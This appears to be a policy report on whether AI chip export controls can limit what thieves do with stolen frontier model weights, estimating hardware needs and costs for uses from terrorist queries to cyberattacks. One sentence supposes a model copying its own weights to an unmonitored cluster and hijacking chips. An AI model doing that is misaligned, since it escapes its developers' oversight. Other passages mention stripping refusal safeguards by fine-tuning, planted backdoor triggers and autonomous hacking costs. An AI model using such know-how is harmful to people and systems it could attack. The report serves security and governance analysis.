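# Tightening compute export controls to limit the use of stolen AI model weights

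## What could a thief do with stolen weights, and why would chips matter?

An AI model such as Claude or GPT is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model vast amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its output. The final weights encode almost everything the model can do, so anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's oversight.

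A thief who copies a model's weights over a network does not get the chips needed to run it. The most capable current models, called frontier models, run on AI chips, which are data-centre processors such as Nvidia's H100. The United States already restricts the export of these chips, above all to China, and those restrictions might serve as a second line of defence behind the developers' own security. A thief with too few chips would have trouble using a stolen frontier model. The difficulty would depend on the thief's plans, which could vary widely in how much computing power, or compute, they require.

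### What theft saves and what it does not

Much of the vocabulary of this subject comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which the US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND focused on weights because they are the product of everything expensive in developing a model: compute, training data and algorithmic work. A thief gets the weights without paying for any of these. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

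According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights lacks only its architecture and the compute for inference. The architecture is the structure the weights fit into. It is a small piece of information that many employees know, and a thief might work it out from the weights. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, and stealing the weights does not reduce the compute it needs. Every question takes some chip time, for as long as the thief uses the model.

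RAND put that cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, roughly a short word or part of one. At half a cent per thousand, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy about 16 trillion tokens, or some 12 trillion words. These are 2024 figures for 2024 models, and a thief with second-rate hardware would pay more. Still, a few thousand answers would cost very little, while running a service for many millions of users could eventually cost about as much as training the model.

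A thief who steals only the weights also gets the finished model without most of the know-how that went into it, which would be needed to build the next one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that this knowledge is scattered through source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and some of it can be passed on in a short conversation. In practice, though, an intruder who can reach the weights can probably reach much of the code and documents too.

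The simplest thing a thief can do with stolen weights is run the model as it is. The thief can also fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behaviour, at far less cost than the original training. The obvious purpose is to remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A third use is to build further models, perhaps by continuing the stolen model's training on new data, having it write training material for a successor, or running many copies of it as AI researchers. A shortage of chips could rule out some of these uses without affecting others.

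### Motives, and the chips each one needs

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee describes as hastily written, gives a useful list of reasons for such a theft. It offers no evidence about what real attackers want, but it covers the main possibilities. It begins with two reasons why theft might not be worthwhile.

A thief could sell access to the stolen model, which would take more chips than almost any other use considered here. Banerjee doubts that this would be profitable. Russia, for instance, lacks the data centres and economies of scale to undercut OpenAI on price, and if the stolen model were new, OpenAI could win customers back by releasing its own best model. A public service would also expose the thief, because developers can train a secret trigger phrase into a model and later type it into a suspect service to see whether the model responds as trained.

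Banerjee also expects little research insight from weights alone, for much the same reason as RAND. The exception is a model that learned the contents of its developer's internal documents in training, because a thief could question it about them. That would take many hours of prompting but not many chips.

The reason to steal weights that matters most for competition between states is early access to an unreleased model. Banerjee imagines a model that makes AI research go five times faster. A lagging country that stole it and used it internally could catch up or overtake the leader. That would take many chips, both to run copies of the model and to run the experiments they design. If compute controls can do anything about stolen weights, one would hope to see an effect in this case.

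Banerjee lists misuse without safeguards as a single item, with mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development as examples, but these differ widely in how many chips they need. A surveillance state has to run a whole population's messages through the model every day, so its costs grow with the number of people it watches. A terrorist who wants advice on a pathogen might need a couple of million tokens, which would cost about ten dollars at RAND's price. The terrorist would still have to find enough chips to hold the model in memory, however few tokens they used.

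Some thieves would not need chips themselves. A hacker might sell the weights to another government, perhaps for $100 million or more, or publish them out of a belief that AI should be open to all. The people who then ran the model would need the chips. Export controls may or may not reach a single buyer, but published weights would be available to anyone who downloaded them, including people in countries that face no controls. Banerjee is unsure whether stolen weights would be worth much to a buyer if free models trail the frontier by only a couple of months, and thinks a state would be unlikely to publish them because that would draw attention to the theft.

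A model could also copy its own weights to an unmonitored computing cluster. It would still need chips, but it could rent or hijack them anywhere, including in its home country. Export controls restrict chip sales by country and customer, so they are poorly suited to this case.

### Three kinds of thief

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the best-resourced state agencies working on their highest-priority missions. A coarser division is more useful for thinking about chips, because an attacker's skill at stealing does not always match how much computing power it has.

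China is the main example of a large state with its own AI industry. RAND cites remarks by the director of the FBI that imply China has a hacking workforce of more than 175,000. It also has engineers who could adapt a stolen model, companies that could build on it, and a large stock of chips. It is less clear how much China wants American weights. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, argued that China's motives for stealing AI had until recently been limited and were now growing. Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, gave cyberattack as the leading reason. An AI system from the company XBow had found more software vulnerabilities than any human on a public leaderboard, and Anthropic was keeping a new model, Mythos, from general release. China would have to steal Mythos to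 find out what it could do. AI companies also held thousands of unrepaired vulnerabilities that their models had found, which made the companies more attractive targets. Stolen technology could also help China's own industry and take customers from American firms.

Lohn also gave several reasons why China might hold back. Chinese developers have mostly competed for users by offering free models that are good enough for many purposes, while American companies race for the highest capability regardless of expense. The Chinese government blocks American AI services, and it was discouraging purchases of American chips even where Washington allowed them. It also has grounds to distrust a foreign model, since researchers have shown that as few as 250 doctored documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger. Lohn called the incentives mixed, which seems right. Lohn also estimated that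 Chinese models have run about half a year behind the American leaders. If so, stealing the current best model would gain China roughly half a year, and chip controls would have to start to constrain China within that time to matter. The gain would be larger if the developer did not plan to release the stolen model for a long while.

A smaller state may be as able as China to steal model weights but have far fewer chips to run the model on. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends between $400 million and $800 million a year on cyber operations. The country has almost no AI industry. In theory, chip controls should work better against such a state than against China, since it starts with few chips and cannot make its own. But it may also need less computing power. A government that hopes to find software flaws or write better fraud messages does not need to serve a billion people, and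 it may be able to rent the chips it lacks in a third country.

Criminal groups and terrorists rank lower on the scale. RAND puts the best-known criminal hackers, well-resourced terrorist organisations and disloyal employees together in its middle class, because defending against any of them takes a similar level of investment. Banerjee is not much concerned about low-skilled thieves, because states would be worse, but allows that they could matter if AI strongly favours attackers. In September 2026 CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported a sign of such a shift, describing how three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, got into OpenAI. The break-in fell far short of stealing terabytes of weights, but it took only three people and a commercial AI model rather than an intelligence service. Groups of this kind would use a few rented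 machines, or somebody else's, so customs officers would have no shipment of chips to inspect.

### What is publicly known about thefts

News coverage up to early December 2026 appears to contain no confirmed theft of the weights of a closed frontier model, meaning one whose developer doesn't release the weights. The closest cases are leaks. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. It cites a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Both companies release the weights of many of their models anyway.

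Criminals have already broken into an AI company. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported two intrusions in one month at Fireworks, which supplies AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. In the second, the attackers got in through an outside cloud provider, ran their own job on the company's development machines, and stole invoices, datasets and "other AI-related data". That phrase is too vague to establish whether they took model weights.

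The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions go undetected for years. A state that had stolen a frontier model would also have every reason to keep its use secret.

The public record contains many cases of distillation, which newspapers and politicians often also call theft. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the same abilities. In February 2026, according to Lawfare, Anthropic said that Chinese labs had collected 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI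 Companies* (2026) named six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. It described distillation as the core of their strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported an effort to extract the private reasoning that the company's models write before they answer. The operators manipulated the model through its ordinary interface, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

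The difference between distillation and theft of weights matters for chip controls because someone who distils a model uses the victim's chips to produce the answers and needs their own only to train the imitation, while a thief must supply the chips for every answer. Distillation also makes theft less worthwhile, since it is a cheaper way to get part of the same result. But it works only on models that the developer lets outsiders use, so theft is the only way to obtain a model that stays inside the company.

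### The case for withholding chips

Cremean (2026) defines an export control as a federal regulation that restricts the movement of goods, services, technology, information or money across a border. Under this broad definition, a government can require a licence to ship chips. It can also restrict foreign customers from renting chips in a data centre and using them over a network, as a US rule in force since 19 November 2026 does. Or it can control the model. A January 2025 rule, which the government never enforced and has since rescinded, covered certain closed weights along with chips, though *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that it exempted any weights a developer had published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access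 to two of its models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide.

Controls on a model, such as licensing requirements, bind the company that lawfully holds it, but a thief will ignore them. Once the weights are stolen, governments can only control what the thief still has to obtain, and chips are the most tangible of those things.

The argument for relying on export controls starts from pessimism about security. RAND's highest security level describes a system that is safe from top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that adequate protection would take far more investment than companies were on course to make. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn that level into requirements, claims only that such defences "could plausibly thwart" those attackers. This doesn't prove that weights cannot be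 protected, and RAND considers them easier to guard than architecture or training data, partly because files of several terabytes are hard to move unnoticed. But a defender has to stop every attempt, because a single successful theft yields a copy that is as useful as the original, can be duplicated for free, and cannot be recalled.

Chips are easier to control than weights. A handful of firms design and make the good ones. They are physical objects that must be manufactured, shipped, housed and powered, and a government can count them. A thief who has one chip can't copy it to get more. A limit on chips also constrains a thief even if nobody has noticed the theft. It may constrain thieves more as models improve, if Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is right that stolen weights become less useful when each answer takes more computing.

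Chips are still not easy to withhold. Lohn told the commission that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth despite the controls. But even imperfect controls can limit a thief. A thief who gets a fifth of the chips they want can run only a fifth as many copies of the model, whereas once one copy of the weights gets out, the developer has lost everything that secrecy was protecting. This advantage disappears for uses that need only a few machines, because a small number of smuggled chips is then enough.

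## How many chips does it take to run a stolen frontier model?

The minimum number of chips a thief needs to run a stolen frontier model depends on memory. An AI chip works on weights stored in the fast memory attached to it, and no single chip has enough for a frontier model, so the thief has to split the model across enough chips to hold all of it. Beyond that minimum, the number depends on how many tasks the thief wants to run at once and how fast.

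Leading American developers do not publish the sizes of their models, so any estimate has to rely on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and measure. The largest is Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). The Beijing company Moonshot AI made it by further training Kimi K3, and both models have 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also a fair stand-in for the American models in ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Closed models may be much larger, in which case the figures below are too low.

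### Room for one copy

A model takes up memory equal to its total number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one, plus working memory for the text it is processing.

The weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 2,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 25 of them. Running the model also takes some working memory, and H100s usually come in servers of eight with fast connections between them, so in practice the thief needs four servers, or 32 chips, which leaves 560 gigabytes free. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 gigabytes. Seven B300s would hold the weights, and a single server of eight would leave 304 gigabytes free.

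Developers usually train models at two bytes (16 bits) per parameter and can then store the parameters at eight bits (one byte) or even four, with some risk to quality. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to tolerate four bits, which would shrink its 2.8 trillion parameters from 5.6 terabytes to 1.4. The download is somewhat larger because some layers stay at higher precision, and Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured it at 1,561 gigabytes. Holding that much takes the memory of 20 H100s, which in practice means three servers. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro running on a single server of eight B300s. Hyperstack got K3 working on hardware it rents out for $64 an hour.

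Commercial operators often use more chips than the minimum. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, a set of instructions for running the model, assigns one copy to 32 H200s (a version of the H100 with 141 gigabytes of memory) or to 16 GB200s. The extra chips provide room for working memory.

A model writing an answer stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, and Somala notes in *Ban the H20* that it can become larger than the weights. Newer designs have shrunk it a lot. According to the specifications in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, only 24 of the model's 93 layers keep a record of every token, at about 512 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, that is roughly 25 kilobytes per token. The other 69 layers keep a fixed amount, perhaps 0.4 gigabytes in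 all. A text of 100,000 tokens therefore takes just under 3 gigabytes, and one of a million tokens, the most K3 accepts, takes about 26.

Three H100 servers holding K3 have about 360 gigabytes of memory left, enough to process about 120 texts of 100,000 tokens at once, or 13 of the maximum length.

### Why one user wastes most of a chip

Kimi K3, like most large models now, is sparse. Its weights are divided into blocks called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, so about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the memory a model needs depends on its total parameters, while the computation depends on the active ones. A thief therefore needs many chips to hold a sparse model but does comparatively little computation with them.

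Each active parameter costs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. For K3 this gives

2 × 104 billion = 208 billion operations per token.

An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second at eight-bit precision. If arithmetic were the only limit, one chip could produce about 9,500 tokens a second.

With a single user, the chip falls far short of that, because it has to fetch the active weights from memory for every new token. At half a byte each, the 104 billion active parameters take up 52 gigabytes, and in practice more, because some layers use two bytes per parameter. The H100's memory can deliver about 3.4 terabytes a second, enough to fetch 52 gigabytes 65 times. Each chip therefore contributes at most 65 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

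Operators get more output from the same chips by batching, or handling many requests together so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. Helix's *SGLang vs DwarfStar vs vLLM+DSpark* gives a small example, with a DeepSeek model on four workstation graphics cards. A single user got 39 tokens a second, while sixteen simultaneous users got about 22 each, or 349 in total. The cards produced about nine times as many tokens, and each user waited less than twice as long.

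Sparse models need especially large batches. If each token uses 16 of 896 experts, a batch of 56 tokens gives each expert only one token on average, and fetching an expert's weights for one token is as wasteful as before. DeepSeek therefore spreads the experts over many chips in different servers, as *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) describes, so that each chip holds only a few experts and receives tokens for them from a very large pool of users. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* recommends 64 or more chips for similar reasons. A thief with eight chips can run the model, but will get much less output from each chip than a thief with 64.

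### From tokens to agents

The best public measurement of such a system at full scale is still DeepSeek's own, from early 2025, when the company was serving its V3 and R1 models on H800s. Each model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same arithmetic speed. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that each eight-chip server processed 73,700 input tokens a second, including those already in the cache, and generated 14,800 output tokens a second.

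Different servers handled input and output, so throughput for the whole fleet has to be calculated from daily totals rather than the separate input and output rates. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours, with each user receiving 20 to 22 tokens a second. DeepSeek put its average use at about 227 servers, or 1,814 chips. The fleet therefore produced 1.94 million output tokens a second, or about 1,070 per chip. At 21 tokens a second for each user, each chip was generating about 50 answers at once on average.

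Outsiders could match this within months. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second per server on 96 H100s, for 2,000-token inputs. LMSYS had the advantage of published weights and a published design, but competent engineers who stole the developer's serving code along with the weights would probably do nearly as well.

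Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many active parameters as DeepSeek's 2025 models. If output per chip falls in proportion, an H100 could sustain about 18 streams of K3 text at 20 tokens a second each, so a thousand streams would take about 55 chips. Memory requirements lead to nearly the same number. A thousand streams of 100,000 tokens each need 2.9 terabytes of cache, and adding one copy of the weights brings the total to about 4.5 terabytes, which fills 56 H100s.

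An AI agent, a model that works through a long task by itself, puts a heavier load on chips than a person chatting does. It takes many steps, rereading its history at each one and calling other programs in between. Caching avoids most of the work of rereading. Moonshot says that more than 90% of the input on its coding service comes from the cache, compared with 56% for DeepSeek in 2025. Chips can also serve other users while an agent waits for another program to finish. But operators often want agents to run faster than 20 tokens a second, which requires smaller batches, so each chip can serve fewer agents at once. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a test of how many coding agents a system can sustain at once, with service levels of 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second for DeepSeek's newest large model.

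SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T* reports measurements of K3 itself from replays of real coding sessions. At 107 tokens a second per user, a system of GB300s (B300s linked together in a rack of 72) sustained about 48 sessions at once. If the copy of K3 occupied eight to sixteen chips, as in the published set-ups above, each chip served three to six agents, and a thousand agents would need about 170 to 330 GB300s. They would need more if SemiAnalysis spread the copy over more chips. A GB300 does roughly two and a half times as many eight-bit operations a second as an H100, so the range is about 400 to 800 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing power). Running agents five times as fast therefore takes roughly ten times as many chips.

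These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because they combine data from one company's chat service with data from another company's laboratory test, and neither source covers an American frontier model.

### What brings the number down

Lowering the precision of the weights is the quickest way to reduce the number of chips needed. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used program for serving models, found that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs four GB300s at eight bits but only two at four bits. A thief who steals a 16-bit copy could in principle cut the memory it needs by almost three-quarters by converting it to four bits. But this reduction works only once, and the developer may have already made it, as Moonshot did.

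Sparse designs have also advanced. Mixtral, a well-known early example, used 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters (28%) for each token, while Kimi K3 uses under 4%. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. With a million tokens of context, it needs 27% as many operations per token as DeepSeek-V3.2, the company's previous model, and 10% as much cache. A thief can't add such features to a finished model without a lot of retraining, so they help the thief only if the developer built them in. Developers that pay for their own chips have a strong reason to do so.

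The thief does control the software, and better software can make the same chips run a model much faster. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) recorded a more than hundredfold improvement on AMD's chips in the 26 days after DeepSeek-V4 came out. The starting point must have been very poor, so gains this large shouldn't be expected routinely, but the result shows how badly a new model may perform on unfamiliar hardware before engineers have worked on it. Many companies share that work publicly for open models, while a thief would have to do it in secret. One useful technique is to have a small model guess the next few tokens and the large one check them all together, which raised K3's speed for a single user on GB300s from 118 tokens a second to 370.

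The largest savings come from using a smaller model. DeepSeek-V4 has a smaller version, V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Before the final stages of training, it beats V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests, with a tenth of the operations per token on very long texts. At four bits per parameter, it would fit on two or three H100s. With more computation per answer, it comes close to the larger V4 at reasoning, though it lags on knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. Foreign Affairs' *China's AI Heist* describes capable open-weight models moving from data centres to laptops and phones. A thief could distil the stolen model into a small one and run that instead. The small model would be much easier to hide and copy, but it would lose some of the original's ability.

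Someone willing to wait may not need AI chips. Featherless, which sells access to open models, considers running Kimi K3 from a server's ordinary memory. The server would have to read 52 gigabytes of active weights for each token, so memory that delivers 576 gigabytes a second would limit it to at most 11 tokens a second. Featherless expects well under that in practice, which it calls fine for overnight jobs and useless for agents. At four tokens a second, the couple of million tokens that a terrorist might want would take about six days. The server needs more than 1.5 terabytes of memory, which is expensive, but export controls on AI chips would not cover it.

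### What pushes it up

Models now write a great deal before they answer. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, explained in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that if a model takes ten seconds over a reply that used to take one, nobody else can use those chips in the meantime. Kimi K3 always reasons before it replies, and at launch its default was maximum effort. V4-Flash makes up for its small size partly by thinking longer, so the extra tokens a small model generates can offset some of what it saves in memory.

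Long texts take up memory that could have been used to serve other users. At K3's maximum of a million tokens each, a thousand agents would need 26 terabytes of cache, raising the number of H100s needed for memory from 56 to about 350.

The models are also growing. In the roughly year and a half between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3, the largest Chinese open models grew fourfold in total parameters and nearly threefold in active ones. Prices suggest that a token from a leading model has not become cheaper. RAND's 2024 estimate of inference cost works out at under $5 per million tokens. Moonshot charges $15 per million for K3's output, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) says this is a third of the price of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading model. This is rough evidence, because prices include profit and cached input costs only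 30 cents per million tokens. But it fits the general pattern that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls quickly, while the compute needed to run the best model of the day does not. A thief who goes to the trouble of stealing weights presumably wants the best model.

### Old chips and export-compliant chips

Training is usually limited by a chip's arithmetic speed, because it processes long stretches of text at once and so does a lot of arithmetic each time it fetches the weights. Generating text is often limited by memory speed instead, because the model produces one token at a time. Somala estimates that chips use 30% to 50% of their arithmetic capacity during training but only about 10% while generating text.

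Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export rules, which restricted chips mainly by arithmetic speed. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) gives the H20's eight-bit speed as 296 trillion operations a second, which is 15% of the H800's. A company would need almost seven H20s to match one H800 in training. But the H20 has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes compared with 80) and more memory bandwidth (4.0 terabytes a second compared with 3.4). Somala and IFP, a US think tank, both say that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. Both argued in 2025 for banning its sale to China.

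The 20% figure holds for small batches. Somala gives it as a peak speed, alongside a comparison of response times for small batches. In large batches, arithmetic speed matters again. LMSYS measured 5,700 output tokens a second on a server of eight H20s running DeepSeek-R1, compared with the 22,300 it had measured on H100s and the 14,800 that DeepSeek reported for H800s. The H20 test used longer inputs than the H100 test, so the comparison isn't exact, but the H20 seems to produce between a quarter and two-fifths of the faster chips' output. That is still much more than the 15% its arithmetic speed would suggest. A thief who wants to run one copy for a handful of people would do as well with H20s as with H100s, or slightly better, but a very large service would need perhaps three or four times as many H20s as H100s.

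Memory matters just as much among chips with the same arithmetic speed. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, an H100 handled 74 tokens a second with each user receiving 50 a second. In *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, an H200 handled 982 under the same conditions, about thirteen times as many. DeepSeek-R1 takes 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which exceeds the 640 gigabytes in a server of eight H100s but fits easily in a server of H200s. Some of the gap may come from differences in software. The H100 does far better at slower speeds per user, as the LMSYS measurement shows.

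Somala estimated in 2025 that a chip one generation old might deliver 60% to 70% of the current generation's inference performance. That now looks too high for the largest models. In SemiAnalysis' comparison for Kimi K3, the GB300 had between 43 and 169 times the output per chip of the H200. Those ratios overstate the difference, because the H200 system was serving a single session and so gained nothing from batching. But even in tests of DeepSeek-R1 that measured only the reading of input, vLLM found the GB300 eight times as fast as the H200. Old chips can still run a frontier model, but they are much worse at running one quickly for many users. A thief who relies on them needs more chips and more electricity, and gets slower output.

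China could also run a stolen model on its own chips, if Huawei can make enough of them. Somala and IFP both estimate that Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 60% of the H100's inference performance, which would be good enough.

The table applies these estimates to a stolen model the size of Kimi K3, with weights stored at four bits. The slow rate is about 20 tokens a second for each agent, with up to 100,000 tokens of context, and the fast rate is about 100 tokens a second. For the fast rate, the H100 column shows equivalent computing power, because actual H100s may not reach that speed with a model this large.

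| Use | H100s or equivalent | B300s or GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| One copy for a few users | 24 | 8 |
| A thousand agents, slow | about 55 | about 22 |
| A thousand agents, fast | 400–800 | 170–330 |
| A million agents, slow | about 55,000 | about 22,000 |
| A million agents, fast | 400,000–800,000 | 170,000–330,000 |

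## Which harmful uses would a shortage of chips prevent?

The effect of a chip shortage depends on how much output the thief needs and how soon. Running one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 takes about 24 H100s, while running a million fast agents takes several hundred thousand.

### Ord's argument that free weights save little

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) sets out the case that stolen weights are losing value. He revised that case eight months later for the research organisation GovAI in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). Developers can improve a model by using more compute to train it, or by letting it use more compute on each answer (inference), mostly by reasoning for longer. Reports in late 2024 suggested that larger training runs were bringing only modest gains, while OpenAI's new reasoning models kept improving as they used more inference.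 Ord considered what would happen if most further progress came from inference.

Stealing a model saves only the cost of training it, so the saving becomes a smaller share of the total bill as the inference behind each answer grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $100 million to train and $100 million a year to run for its users. Stealing it saves half the first year's bill. If inference per answer grows a hundredfold and training compute stays the same, running the model costs $10 billion a year, and stealing it saves about 1% of the first year's bill. Ord adds that even this saving shrinks over time, because a model of GPT-4's level was getting about four times cheaper to train each year.

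With the same rise in inference, a given stock of chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A thief with enough chips for 10,000 agents could then run only 100.

This reasoning applies to a thief who wants to use the model about as widely as its owner does. In the GovAI report, Ord adds that some thieves want only a few very good answers, for instance about how to get hold of chemical or biological weapons. They can spend a hundred times as much on each answer and still not spend much. Heavy inference may even help them, because it lets weaker models reach the level they need. Ord's earlier paper offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. A hundredfold increase in inference would then be worth

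10^(0.7 × 2) ≈ 25 times as much training compute.

Someone willing to run a free open-weight model for long enough might not need to steal weights, although Ord notes that many techniques stop helping after a certain amount of inference.

The hundredfold rise would make some difference to a terrorist who wants advice on a pathogen. A server with no AI chips could write a couple of million tokens in six days but would need about 19 months to write 200 million, so the terrorist would now want AI chips. If the work can be split into parallel attempts, 24 H100s could finish it in about a day by writing about 120 long texts at once, at 20 tokens a second each. This would cost about $1,700, assuming, as all the estimates below do, that an H100 rents for $3 an hour.

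### Terrorists, states and falling prices

Ryan Kidd made a similar argument about terrorist groups and states that steal a model in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a January 2025 post. At the time, running OpenAI's o3 model at full effort cost about $3,000 per puzzle on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI. Kidd expected terrorist groups to struggle to find the money or hardware to get much output from such a model. Kidd thought that if a state stole one, whichever country had more chips and electricity might still outcompete the other.

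The claim about terrorists depends on inference staying expensive. Kidd noted that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year, and at that rate the $3,000 puzzle would cost around $40 to solve by December 2026. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. High inference costs might keep a new ability out of a small group's reach for a year or two, but probably not much longer.

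Kidd's claim about states is more convincing because it is about competition. If each answer comes to require a hundred times as much inference, the model's owner needs the extra computation as well as the thief, so an owner with ten times the thief's chips can still do ten times as much work. That advantage matters in a race to do research or win customers, but much less if the thief wants to shut down a power grid, since running more copies of the same model does little to help the victim.

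### Better weights or more inference?

Ord's argument assumes that the weights stop improving much and that the gains come from inference. Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, allow a rough check of this. AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model can get in attacking them on its own. It compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

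More inference does make a model better at hacking, but in this case better weights helped much more than ten times the inference. With 10 million tokens each, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of an attack on a company network, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8.

One possible explanation is that developers also use inference during training. They can have a model reason at length about hard problems and then train its successor on the best solutions, so that the successor needs less reasoning to do as well. The writer Gwern, in a comment under Kidd's post, suggested that producing such training data was much of the point of OpenAI's reasoning models. Ord treats this possibility separately and considers its effects harder to predict. It would help a thief, because the developer has already run the inference and the stolen weights contain the result.

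### What a cyberattack costs

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on how much inference a serious attack needs. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a company network that took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike some earlier ranges, it has no deliberate weakness for the model to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the quickest cost $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

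At $3 per chip-hour, $168 pays for 56 chip-hours, or three to four H100s running for 15.4 hours. At $2 it pays for 84 chip-hours, and at $5 about 34. The actual usage may be even lower, because the $168 probably includes OpenAI's profit. A fast agent running Kimi K3 uses less than the computing power of one H100, though GPT-6.2 Astra may be a much larger model.

However, three or four chips wouldn't hold the weights. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs 24 H100s, which would cost about $1,100 to rent for 15.4 hours. A group that attacked several networks at once would pay less per network.

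Real attacks would be harder than this one. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model extra access to the network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not apply to the public versions. A thief could also remove the safeguards, so in that respect the test is a fair guide to what a stolen model could do.

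The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard and none of those rated elite. Some targets may therefore be beyond the model however much compute a thief buys. For the rest, a thief can make up for a low success rate with more attempts. If only one attempt in a hundred worked, each success would take 5,600 chip-hours and cost $16,800. Twenty-four H100s running constantly could do that in ten days, and many criminal gangs could afford it.

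Open-weight models can be cheaper to use for hacking than closed ones. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a 100-million-token test on one of AISI's cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes another test, in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. A small group of hackers is therefore more likely to lack a good enough model than enough chips. Stolen weights would give the group that model, and a shortage of chips would do little to stop it.

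### Uses that need scale

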